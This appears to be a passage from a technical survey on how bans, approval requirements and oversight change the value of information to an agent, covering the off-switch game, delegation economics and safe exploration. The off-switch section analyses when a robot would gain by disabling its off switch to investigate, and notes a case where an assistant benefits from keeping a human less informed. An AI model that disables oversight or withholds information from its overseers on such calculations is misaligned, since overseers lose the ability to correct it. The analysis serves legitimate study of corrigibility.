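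In the sales example, an assistant with x = 0.1 would choose R. A log has a four-in-five chance of clearing the program completely, and otherwise it raises x to 0.5. If S is allowed, the assistant can switch to S when the log doesn't clear the program, so the log is worth 0.06. Without S, the log is worth nothing.

At even odds, however, banning S raises the value of perfect information from 0.2 to 0.5. This is consistent with the proposition, which allows a removal to raise the value of some signals at some starting beliefs, but not of all signals at all starting beliefs. Banning R lowers the value of every signal at every belief, because R is refining when the assistant has L and S, while banning S has mixed effects.

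The condition about leftovers excludes cases where the agent effectively gets a new problem. Suppose S yields 1 instead of 0.8. The assistant can always choose S, so it never needs information. Neither repair is strictly best at any belief, so if the company forbids S, there are no leftovers. The assistant then has a real decision to make, and every signal is worth at least as much as before.

If S is worth 0.99, the proposition applies again, because each repair is strictly best for an assistant that is more than 99% sure of the fault. Banning S would raise the value of perfect information at even odds from 0.01 to 0.5, but it would fail Whitmeyer's test because it would lower the value of some signals at other beliefs. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how a ban will affect a particular agent whose beliefs and sources are known.

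Whitmeyer shows that even when the agent's starting belief is known, a consequential removal can make every signal more valuable only if the new best action was never better than the old one in any state. This result applies when one action is clearly best before the removal and one is clearly best after it. It does not apply at even odds in the sales example, because L and R tie once S is gone, and the ban there makes every signal worth at least as much as before. At x = 0.4, the ban makes some signals worth more and others worth less. It raises the value of perfect information from 0.2 to 0.4. But a log that either proves the data are at fault or leaves the assistant at even odds was worth 0.04 before the ban and is worth zero after it.

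Whitmeyer suggests using the theory to test people's rationality by giving them an extra refining bet and checking that they will pay more for information. The test could also run in reverse, by taking a refining option away from an agent and checking that it does not start paying more.

### Extra options and extra decisions

De Lara identifies exactly what all changes that make information more valuable have in common, and illustrates it with a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. The diner has a main course and chooses a starter. If she can also choose a dessert, any information about the restaurant is worth at least as much as before, because it can improve both choices. If she can have a starter or a dessert but not both, information may be worth more or less than before.

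The diner who gets both a starter and a dessert can choose each separately, and her total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two. Her value function is therefore the sum of two value functions, and the value of any signal is the sum of its values for the two choices. By Good's theorem, neither of these values can be negative.

De Lara's main result is that this is the only way to make information more valuable at every belief. If one agent values every signal at least as much as another does, the first agent's problem is equivalent to the other agent's problem plus a second decision, with the two payoffs added. The second decision may be artificial. For example, suppose an assistant has only L and S but may also take a side bet that wins 0.2 if the data are at fault and loses 0.8 if the program is. This assistant gets the same expected payoffs as one with L, R and S. Choosing S and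 taking the bet gives the same payoff as R.

Losing a whole task affects the value of an agent's information differently from losing one option within a task. Suppose the assistant chooses how to repair the report and whether to warn the shops, and the payoffs from the two decisions add up. If the company takes away the warning decision, each signal loses exactly what it was worth for that decision and keeps what it was worth for the repair, so no signal can gain value. If the company instead removes one repair option, some signals may gain value and others may lose it, depending on the payoffs and the assistant's beliefs.

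### Forbidding the safe option on purpose

An employer could use such a ban to make an agent investigate more. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, studies when this is worth doing. In his model, a principal delegates a decision to an agent, who gathers information and then decides. The two agree completely on what to do once the facts are known, but only the agent has to put effort into investigating, so he may investigate too little.

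Szalay's simplest example has three states in a row, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and one action to match each state. The principal and the agent each lose nothing if the action matches the state, 4 if it misses by one step, and 16 if it misses by two.

Without information, the agent picks the middle action and expects to lose 3. Learning the state would save him 3, so he investigates only if investigating costs him less than 3. But it would also save the principal 3, so together they would gain from any investigation that costs less than 6.

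Now the principal forbids the middle action. An uninformed agent has to pick one of the two end actions, and expects to lose 7. An informed agent loses 4 when the middle state occurs and nothing otherwise, so he expects to lose 1. Learning the state now saves him 6, so he will investigate if doing so loses him less than 6.

The ban also prevents the agent from doing the right thing in the middle state. With the ban, the principal and agent together lose 2 plus the cost of investigating. Without the ban, they lose 6 if the agent stays ignorant and picks the middle. The ban is therefore worthwhile only if investigating costs between 3 and 4. At a cost of 3.5, the principal gains 2 from the ban and the agent loses 1.5, so she can compensate him and still be better off.

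Szalay's full model has a continuous range of actions and an agent who doesn't respond to financial rewards. The agent's effort determines his chance of learning the state exactly, and if he fails he learns nothing. If the principal forbids anything, she should forbid a band of actions centred on the one he would choose if he learned nothing. A wider band produces more effort, because it always hurts an uninformed agent but hurts an informed one only when the right action falls inside it. Forbidding extreme actions would reduce effort, since only an informed agent wants them.

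The best ban may be small, or it may be best to have none. An agent who cares little about the outcome responds too weakly to make a ban worthwhile, and one who cares a great deal needs no encouragement to gather information. In one of Szalay's calculations, the best ban covers about 4.5% of the range of actions when all states are equally likely. It grows to about 17% when 99% of the probability lies on the two extreme states, because an informed agent then rarely wants a forbidden action.

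Szalay gives the example of criminal courts. The judge has to convict or acquit, even if the evidence turns out to be inconclusive, and so has more reason to study the case. Szalay contrasts his result with Bengt Holmström's earlier work on delegation, in which the agent already has his information but wants something different from the principal. In that case, the principal should forbid the extreme options.

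Whitmeyer explains that his theorem is compatible with Szalay's result because Szalay's principal knows what the agent believes and how he can learn, and tailors the ban to both. The company in the sales example would need similar knowledge. If the assistant starts at even odds and can learn the fault at a cost of 0.3, banning S raises the company's payoff from 0.8 to 1, assuming the company gets the same payoff as the assistant but doesn't bear the cost. But if the assistant starts at x = 0.2 and has only the weak signal, the ban removes its reason to look.

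The principal also has to keep her word. If the agent investigates and learns nothing, both would prefer the middle action. An agent who expects her to allow it has no extra reason to investigate. Szalay therefore limits his model to cases where the principal can't change the rules afterwards, or where her reputation keeps her from doing so.

### Repeated choices and learning by acting

The theorems of Whitmeyer and De Lara cover a single decision made after the agent receives information from an outside source. They extend to some sequences of decisions. Whitmeyer shows that repeating a decision makes information more valuable, and De Lara notes that two successive decisions count as an added decision if their payoffs are added together and the state stays the same. But these extensions assume that the agent learns nothing from its earlier choices and that those choices don't change its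 later options.

The results can change when acting is a way to learn. Suppose the same fault returns on three nights and the assistant sees each morning whether its repair worked, so trying L once reveals the fault. If all three actions are available and the two faults are equally likely, using S every night earns 2.4. Guessing a repair on the first night and making the right one afterwards earns 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 on average, so the assistant does that whether or not the company bans S. Perfect information at the start would raise the total to 3, so it is worth 0.5 with or without the ban. For a single night, by contrast, the ban raised its value from 0.2 to 0.5.

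Now suppose the company forbids L instead. R still reveals the fault on the first night, but if the program is at fault, the assistant can only fall back on S. Trying R first earns 2.3 on average, which is less than the 2.4 from using S throughout. The assistant therefore reissues old figures every night and never finds out what was wrong.

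## What if the agent may be overruled or must wait?

An agent that needs approval can still choose any of its actions, but the one it chooses may never take effect. In the simplest case, if the agent's choice goes through with probability p, every signal is worth p times what it would be worth to an agent that nobody could overrule.

### The basic rule

Let U(d) be the expected payoff of the default that replaces a blocked choice. If the agent decides now, its expected payoff is

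p V(μ) + (1 − p) U(d)

If the agent sees a signal first, its expected payoff is

p E_s[V(μ_s)] + (1 − p) U(d)

The last term is the same in both, because the signal doesn't change the default and the agent's possible new beliefs average out to its current one. Subtracting leaves

value of information = p × (E_s[V(μ_s)] − V(μ))

In the sales example with two repairs and even odds, a log that always identifies the fault is worth 0.5 to an assistant that can act without approval. If reading the log lowers the payoff by 0.3, an assistant that needs approval should read it only if 0.5p is more than 0.3, where p is the probability of approval, so p must be above 0.6. At the approval rates Anthropic reports for Claude Code, the log would be worth 0.485 if the assistant needs approval for a single command, but only 0.305, just above the 0.3 threshold, if it needs approval for a plan.

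Since p multiplies the value of every signal equally, it doesn't change which of two free signals is better. A lower p only reduces how much the agent should give up to get a signal, and an experimenter can test this by varying p.

The rule also assumes that the agent investigates before it learns whether its recommendation will be accepted. Suppose the employee instead says in advance whether he will accept whatever repair the assistant recommends. The assistant then reads the log only if he says yes, and its expected gain is 0.2p, which is positive for any p above zero. At p = 0.5, the assistant investigates half the time if it gets his answer in advance, but never if it gets the answer afterwards.

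### When approval depends on the choice or the evidence

The rule fails if some choices are more likely to be carried out than others. Suppose the employee always approves a repair to the program and never approves one to the data, and leaving the files alone is worth 0. The average approval rate for the two repairs is 1/2, so the rule gives a perfect log a value of 0.25. But the log is worth nothing, because the assistant can do no better than propose the program repair whatever the log contains.

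It also fails if the employee takes the assistant's evidence into account. Suppose he approves half of all unexplained repairs, but 90% of those that come with a log entry. The assistant's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 without the log and 0.9 with a perfect log. The log is now worth 0.65, more than it was worth to an assistant that could act without approval, because it improves both the assistant's choice and the chance of approval.

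In the extreme case, the employee ignores the assistant's choice but reads the log it found and picks the repair himself. The implementation probability is then zero, but the log is still worth the full 0.5 if he would otherwise have guessed.

Investigating can also make approval less likely. Suppose the employee would approve 90% of uninvestigated repairs but distrusts an assistant that opens certain files. Without opening them, the assistant has an expected payoff of 0.45. Opening them lowers that payoff if the approval rate falls below 45%, even if the files show with certainty which repair is right. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because investigating changes what the agent can do.

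### Supervision and initiative

Economists have studied a version of this problem in firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager may have the right to overrule a subordinate but still accept his proposals because the subordinate knows more.

In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out at most one of several projects, which look identical until someone investigates. Some projects are so bad that neither party would choose one uninformed. The agent chooses his effort e, which is the probability that he learns what every project is worth and which gives him disutility g(e). The principal also investigates, and learns the same facts with probability E. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed,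 she accepts his.

The agent gets b from his favourite project, and βb on average from hers, where β measures how far the principal's choice suits him. His expected payoff is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

He does best by raising his effort until the marginal cost equals the marginal gain:

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Each extra bit of effort is harder for the agent than the last, so closer supervision (a higher E) makes him investigate less (a lower e). This is the basic rule with p = 1 − E, since the agent gets βb from an informed principal whatever he has learned.

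The principal can lose more from the agent's reduced initiative than she gains from what she learns. Suppose effort costs the agent e²/2 and b is 0.8, so e = 0.8(1 − E). The principal gets 1 from her favourite project and 0.9 on average from the agent's. If she never investigates, the agent succeeds 80% of the time and she expects 0.72. If she learns the facts herself 20% of the time, his success rate falls to 64% and she expects 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.66, before subtracting the cost of her own effort.

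The principal may find it hard not to check the agent's work, though, because once he has done it she gains by checking. A promise not to check wouldn't be credible, so Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm should give each manager more subordinates than she can easily supervise. Urgent decisions have a similar effect, since a principal with little time is more likely to accept a proposal after a brief look.

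Aghion and Tirole contrast their result with models of monitoring, in which both sides already know what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and more checking improves behaviour. In their own model, supervision discourages effort because the agent's job is to find out what should be done. The result also depends on the agent's dislike of effort, without which he would investigate fully at any E below 1.

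Giving the agent the right to decide usually makes him investigate more. But if he already knows of a project that suits him and harms the principal, he may choose it instead of investigating. The principal should then rule that project out, much as Szalay's principal forbids the choice that an uninformed agent would make.

Supervision also affects what the agent reports. Suppose he has early information that would help the principal investigate. If he shares it, she is more likely to be informed, which gives him βb, but he is less likely to get his own way, which is worth eb. So he shares it only if β is greater than e. An agent with the right to decide has no such reason to hide it, because in the basic model the principal can't use it to overrule him.

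### When the overruler's decision is information

Aghion and Tirole's agent would rather not be overruled, but an agent that wants whatever its overseer wants may welcome being overruled, because it can learn from her decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to maximise a human's payoff but is unsure what she wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

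Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 or −6 to its user with equal probability, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 5 on average. If she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 6 = 3.4. The robot should wait as long as she is wrong less than 37.5% of the time.

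If a coin flip decided instead whether the action went ahead, waiting would be worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot facing a fixed chance p of approval never gains by waiting, because it can do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off. Waiting is worthwhile because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good for her. They compare their theorem for a perfectly rational human to the result that free information never has negative expected value.

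They also derive a formula for a human who makes mistakes. Let the robot's belief about the action's value be a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², and let π be the probability that she allows the action, given its true value. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |m| Pr(C)

π′ is how fast her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrides what the robot would have done on its best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her overrides aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. Waiting is therefore most attractive to a robot that is very unsure and has a perceptive overseer. At the other extreme, the paper suggests that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

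If the robot is certain of the action's value, the first term is zero, and an overseer who sometimes errs can only make things worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the human first communicates her preferences. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty will always defer and be too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this inefficiency is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

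The off-switch game also shows why an approval rate is a poor guide to how much an agent should investigate. Suppose the robot can't act without approval, but can learn whether the action is worth +10 or −6. It then proposes only good actions. If it could act without approval, this knowledge would be worth 5 − 2 = 3. The table gives the value of the knowledge under three overseers, each of whom approves half of an uninformed robot's proposals.

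| Overseer | Payoff from proposing without investigating | Payoff from proposing only good actions | Value of the robot's own information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flips a coin | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Errs 20% of the time | 3.4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Never errs | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The basic rule would give 1.5 in every row, which is right only for the coin. The better the overseer, the less the robot gains from investigating for itself, because she already catches the mistakes that investigating would have prevented. The same would be true of an agent that can ask a mentor before a dangerous step.

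This can work against oversight if the robot can disable its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. In the example, a robot facing an overseer who errs 20% of the time could raise its payoff from 3.4 to 5 by doing this, so it would investigate if that reduced its payoff by less than 1.6.

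### When each side sees something different

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the assistant still want the same thing, but each may have information the other lacks.

In one example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

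| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, she doesn't know which code it has, so she approves only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern. She still approves only on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4.

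Garber and colleagues prove that if one side's information adds nothing to what the other knows, the better-informed side can make every decision without loss. Telling the human more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the human's system, she at first knows only whether hers is 1.x or 2.0, and the assistant does best by always asking. Once she knows the exact version, it does best to run one of its two types of code without asking and to ask only about the other. This is worth 4/3, compared with 7/6 for asking about both, because her new knowledge is more useful when a request also tells her which type of code she is judging.

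An agent's reason to investigate also depends on whether it can report what it finds. If the assistant in the original example doesn't check its code, the best it can do is ask permission, for a payoff of 1. If it checks but can't act without permission or explain its request, it should drop legacy code and ask only about modern code, for a payoff of 5/4. If it checks and can act alone, the payoff is 7/4. If it must ask but can tell her which code it has, she approves only matching code and the payoff is 2. Checking therefore raises the payoff by 1/4, 3/4 and 1 in these three cases. The assistant has more reason to check when it needs permission but can explain itself than when it can act alone but can't communicate.

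A limited channel doesn't always have this effect on deference. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking, although the extra message can't lower the shared payoff. They also find that if the human infers nothing from being asked, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so an assistant might have reason to keep her less informed. They assume that asking carries no penalty and happens once, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

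### Gathering information for later

Delay makes information less valuable if the world can change before the agent's choice takes effect. Suppose the assistant picks a repair tonight that goes live tomorrow morning. The fault stays the same overnight with probability h. Otherwise, it is equally likely to be in the program or the data by morning. A log that reveals tonight's fault is worth 0.5h, so h has the same effect as an implementation probability.

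Now suppose the assistant can only read tonight, but may get permission to repair the report tomorrow, again with probability p. The fault won't change, and reading the log still costs 0.3. If the log will still be there tomorrow, the assistant should wait for permission before reading it, because reading it tonight wastes 0.3 if permission doesn't come. But if the company's system deletes the log overnight, or permission will come too late to leave time for reading, the assistant should read the log tonight as long as p is more than 0.6. An agent that can't yet act therefore has much more reason to collect evidence that won't last than evidence it can collect later.

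Sometimes information arrives without any effort, and the agent must decide whether to wait for it. Environmental economists have studied this decision for actions that can't be undone, such as building on wild land. The classic treatment is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the case as one in which facts about the consequences arrive with time, whether or not anyone builds. The prospect of learning these facts strengthens the argument for postponing, and quasi-option value measures this effect. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains it as the value of learning given that the option has been preserved.

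Suppose a company can permanently delete an old database. As in the off-switch example, deletion is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, and an audit tomorrow will reveal which. Deleting tonight also saves a fee x, so its expected value is 2 + x. Waiting is worth 5 with the audit and would be worth 2 without it, so the quasi-option value is 3. The company should wait if x is less than 3.

If x is 4, it should delete the database tonight, although the quasi-option value is still 3. The published version of Fisher and Hanemann's note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1987), points out that with this kind of learning, quasi-option value is always positive, but the net benefit of preservation may not be. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the whole decision. If x is 1, a company that expected no audit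 would act tonight and get 3. The audit raises this to 5, so the value of information is 2, while the quasi-option value is 3.

An approval queue makes an agent wait, but the delay helps only if someone can still change the decision. For example, the assistant could revise its proposal after the audit, or the employee could reject it because of what the audit found. Nobody can use the findings if the choice made tonight takes effect tomorrow regardless.

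### Choosing a plan that can change

An agent can sometimes prepare for this by choosing a first step that can be revised later. *A Measure of Decision Flexibility* (Shachter and Mandelbaum, 1996) distinguishes two kinds of flexible plan. A robust plan does reasonably well whatever happens, like an investment that performs acceptably in most markets. An adaptive plan can be changed when new information arrives, like an investment that is easy to sell. Reissuing last week's sales figures is a robust choice, and an assistant that makes it has little need to consult the log. An adaptive plan is only worth choosing if the information is likely to come and the agent will be able to use it.

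In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (1995) use the example of a host planning a party to show how to value adaptive plans. In sunshine, the party is worth $100 outdoors, $90 on the porch and $40 indoors. In rain, those values are $0, $20 and $50. The chance of sun is 70%, so the expected value is $70 outdoors and $69 on the porch.

The porch is also the only choice the host can revise. On the day, she can pay $1 for a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time, and another $5 to move the party. If she moves it outdoors when the forecast is sun and indoors when it is rain, the plan is worth about $73. This makes the porch the best first step by about $3, although it was slightly worse as a final choice. If she had already committed to the garden, the forecast would be worthless because she could no longer move the party.

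But suppose she needs her landlord's permission to move the party, and won't get his answer until after she has bought the forecast. If the probability that he agrees is p, choosing the porch and buying the forecast is worth about 68 + 5.3p dollars. This beats the $70 from committing to the garden only if p is more than about 0.38. If permission is less likely than that, she should commit to the garden and not buy the forecast.

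## What can an agent learn when its experiments are restricted?

The party host could always buy the forecast, and her restrictions affected only whether she could use it. Other restrictions limit what an agent can find out. If a company lets its assistant read records but not run tests, the assistant can't get some answers, however valuable they would be.

### Watching and intervening

Suppose a backup job (X) and the sales program (Y) each run late on half of all nights. On 90% of nights they are either both late or both on time. One job delays the other, but the logs don't show which was held up first, and the assistant thinks both directions are equally likely. The company will pay to fix one job. The fix is worth 1 if that job causes the delays and 0 otherwise.

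If X causes Y, both jobs are late on 45% of nights, both are on time on 45%, only X is late on 5%, and only Y is late on 5%. The percentages are the same if Y causes X. Every log entry is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, so the assistant gets 0 bits about the direction of causation, however many nights of logs it reads.

Now let the assistant delay the backup on purpose. If X causes Y, the sales program will be late with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, delaying the backup does nothing to the sales program, which is late with probability 0.5 as usual. A late sales program raises the assistant's probability that X is the cause from 50% to 64%, and a punctual one lowers it to 17%. With H(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability p, the trial yields

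H(0.7) − ½ H(0.9) − ½ H(0.5) ≈ 0.15 bits

One trial raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.7, and ten trials raise it to about 0.94. If the company forbids the assistant to delay either job, knowing the direction would still be worth 0.5, but the assistant cannot learn it.

An agent banned from experimenting directly may still be able to do so indirectly. Perhaps the assistant can't change either job but can fill up the backup disk, which makes the backup late nine times in ten and affects the sales program only through the backup. The sales program is then late with probability 0.82 if X causes Y and 0.5 if it doesn't. Checking whether it is late gives the assistant about 0.08 bits per night, so it can still find the answer but needs more nights.

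Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim studied agents that know the causal diagram but can't set some of its variables. Their 2019 procedure identifies which of the remaining interventions could still be the best. These can include interventions that would have no use without the restriction. For example, an agent might fill a disk to delay a backup, but only if it couldn't delay the backup directly.

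Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines showed in the mid-2000s that an investigator who can randomise only one variable at a time may need N − 1 experiments to work out the causal relations among N variables. One who can randomise any number at once needs at most about log₂ N + 1. For eight variables, that is seven experiments compared with four. Both results assume that no hidden factor affects several variables. If a slow network might be delaying both jobs, then delaying the backup can't distinguish this from the sales program delaying the backup, because the sales program would be unaffected in either case. The assistant would have to delay the sales program as well to tell them apart.

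### Experiments that an agent never chooses

An agent may also be free to run an experiment but see no reason to. In *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026), an agent repeatedly chooses an intervention and a set of variables to observe. It plans over its beliefs, as a Bayes-adaptive agent does. The paper defines a steady state as one where the agent's best action, given its beliefs, never produces evidence that would change those beliefs.

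One of its examples is an imaginary tribe that prays before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises after every prayer, as it would without one, so praying never tests the belief. Skipping a prayer would test it, but the tribe is certain that this would be a disaster. In another example, a colonial governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. His beliefs are also false, but the action he prefers happens to expose the error.

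An agent can therefore learn more when an action is taken away. If someone stopped the tribe from praying one morning, they would find out that the sun rises anyway. But an agent learns less if a ban removes the action that would have revealed the answer, as when the company stopped the assistant from repairing the sales program and it went back to reissuing old figures.

Halpern and colleagues also model an agent that suspects its beliefs leave something out. The agent assigns each action a probability of producing a surprise, and assigns a value to being surprised. They observe that an action with a low expected reward but a good chance of a surprise appeals to such an agent only when actions with higher expected rewards are unavailable. A constrained agent may therefore experiment more than an unconstrained one, because it gives up less by experimenting.

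### Paying to see

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent sees the reward after every action. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) drops this assumption. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to incur a fixed query cost c to see the reward. It receives the reward even if it doesn't see it, and aims to maximise total reward minus total query costs.

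Suppose the assistant has ten repairs to make with the two scripts from earlier. The old script works six times in ten, and the new one is equally likely to work always or never. Each working repair earns 1, but the assistant learns whether a repair worked only if it pays an accountant c to check. Using only the old script earns 6 on average. Trying the new script once, paying for the check, and then using the better script earns an average of 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 − c = 7.7 − c, so the check is worth buying if c is less than 1.7. Trying the new script once without a check earns an average of 0.5 instead of 0.6 and teaches the assistant nothing. Krueger and colleagues point out that, in choices of this kind, an agent should explore an option it thinks inferior only if it will pay to see the result.

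They also show that the best strategy is to query for some number of steps and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth making at one step, it won't be worth making at the next, because the agent will know no more and have less time to use the answer.

The difficulty is in knowing when to stop. One more result seldom changes which option looks best, so an agent that values queries one at a time stops too soon, just as it would refuse to listen once for the tiger. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that looks further ahead. The agent estimates m, the number of queries in a row that it would take for the second-best option to draw level with the best. It keeps paying as long as

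c × m < α × (expected loss from committing now)

where α is a number that the designer sets. Otherwise it commits to the option that looks best. In their experiments, this rule never quite beat its competitors, but its performance held up better when the query cost changed.

Charging an agent a fee for feedback reduces its reward and also slows its learning. Regret here is the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option and never being charged the fee. Over n steps, the worst-case regret of a good learner grows roughly as n^(1/2) if it sees every reward for free, and as n^(2/3) if it is charged for each one it sees. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000. Regret grows faster with the fee because two nearly equal options take many trials to tell apart, and the agent is charged the full fee on each of those trials, whereas an ordinary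 learner loses only the small difference between the options.

When actions lead from one state to another, the routes open to the agent determine which rewards are worth seeing. A chess player gains nothing from learning the value of the opening position, because every game starts there. Krueger and colleagues test this with a long corridor that splits in two at the end, where the agent takes a penalty each time it queries a reward. An ideal agent would query only at the two ends, since it has to walk the corridor in any case. Closing one branch would leave a single path, and then no query would be worth the penalty. Schulze and Evans (2018) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, which treats the whole problem as Bayes-adaptive planning, that the agent should query everywhere if the fork comes at the start instead.

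In other models, the agent incurs a penalty for observing the state of the world but not for observing its reward. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, train an agent to maximise its rewards minus these penalties. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, split each action into a control action, which affects the environment, and a measurement action, which affects what the agent can observe. Their agent chooses the control action while ignoring uncertainty about future states, then measures only if the estimated value of measuring justifies the penalty. This takes less computation than exact planning, which must consider how each control action changes later uncertainty, and they prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose by using this method.

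The shortcut of ignoring future uncertainty looks less suitable for an agent that often can't measure. For example, if a robot isn't allowed to use its camera in one hall, a full planner might follow the wall to avoid getting lost, but a planner that ignores future uncertainty has no reason to prefer the wall to the direct route.

*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies an agent that decides whether to measure before it chooses a control action. The agent can use the result immediately, but measuring also affects the next state. Similarly, if an assistant questions an employee before every step, he might be less willing to answer the next day.

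### When the reward may stay hidden

An agent can't always see its rewards, even if it is willing to give up some reward to do so. In 2024, Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced the monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, in which every action in the task still earns a reward but a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The agent chooses one action in the task and another that affects the monitor, then observes either the reward or a blank. The monitor can have its own states, and using it can reduce the agent's total reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent turns monitoring on and off with a button and loses some reward while it is on. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but the task and the rewards she would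 give if she were there stay the same.

Many learning algorithms explore by optimism, treating each option as excellent until evidence shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* describes a case where this fails. A small coin is close by and a large one is further away, and the agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button first. An optimistic agent that doesn't press the button never gets evidence against either coin, so it keeps rating both as excellent and takes the nearer one. To learn which is better, it has to press the button, which looks like wasted effort if the agent considers only the reward.

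*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if the agent can never observe any reward. In the paper's method, an agent that can observe some rewards learns a model of them and uses it to predict the ones it can't observe. This works only to the extent that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. For example, an assistant that has received feedback only on small repairs could badly misjudge a large one.

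### Growing a safe set

Designers may also forbid any experiment that could do harm, but the agent doesn't know beforehand which experiments those are. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) developed an algorithm for this case, called SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where the algorithm must find an effective pattern without trying any harmful ones.

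SafeOpt looks for the option with the highest payoff while trying only options whose payoff is at least a threshold h. It starts from a seed set of options already known to be safe. It also needs a number L that limits how quickly the payoff can change from one option to a similar one. It then repeats four steps:

1. It uses the results so far to calculate a lower and an upper bound on each option's payoff. The bounds come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar options tend to have similar payoffs.
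2. It certifies a new option as safe if some certified option has a lower bound of at least h + L × d, where d is the distance between the two. Even if the payoff falls as fast as it can over that distance, it stays at or above h.
3. Among the certified options, it finds those that might be the best and those that might allow it to certify more.
4. It tries whichever of these it is most uncertain about.

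The table gives the payoffs in an example with twelve settings and a threshold of 0, where the payoffs of neighbouring settings can differ by at most 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, each trial reveals the payoff exactly.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

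The algorithm starts with setting 0, which pays 2 and so certifies settings 1 and 2. Setting 2 pays 3, which certifies everything up to 5, and setting 5 pays 1, which certifies 6. Setting 6 pays only 0.5, so the algorithm can't rule out that setting 7 pays −0.5. It stops there and chooses setting 2, which had the highest payoff it found.

Every setting in the table is safe, and setting 11 yields 4.2. But the algorithm could establish this only by trying setting 7, which it isn't allowed to do. Sui and colleagues show that this limit applies to any algorithm that has the same information and must be certain of safety. They therefore guarantee only that, with high probability, SafeOpt will never try an unsafe option and will come close to the best option it can safely reach.

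Later versions are also limited to the options they can reach safely. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety limits at once and proves that its algorithm explores the whole safely reachable set but can't go beyond it. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for robots, finds the best option overall only if that option is in the safely reachable set.

A small amount of outside information would get the algorithm past setting 6, but more computation would not. If an employee who knows the machine confirms that setting 9 is safe, the algorithm can try it, certify settings 7 to 11, and find the payoff of 4.2, so the confirmation is worth 1.2. With a more cautious assumption about L, allowing for changes of 2 between neighbouring settings, the algorithm would stop earlier, at setting 4.

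### Mistakes that can't be undone

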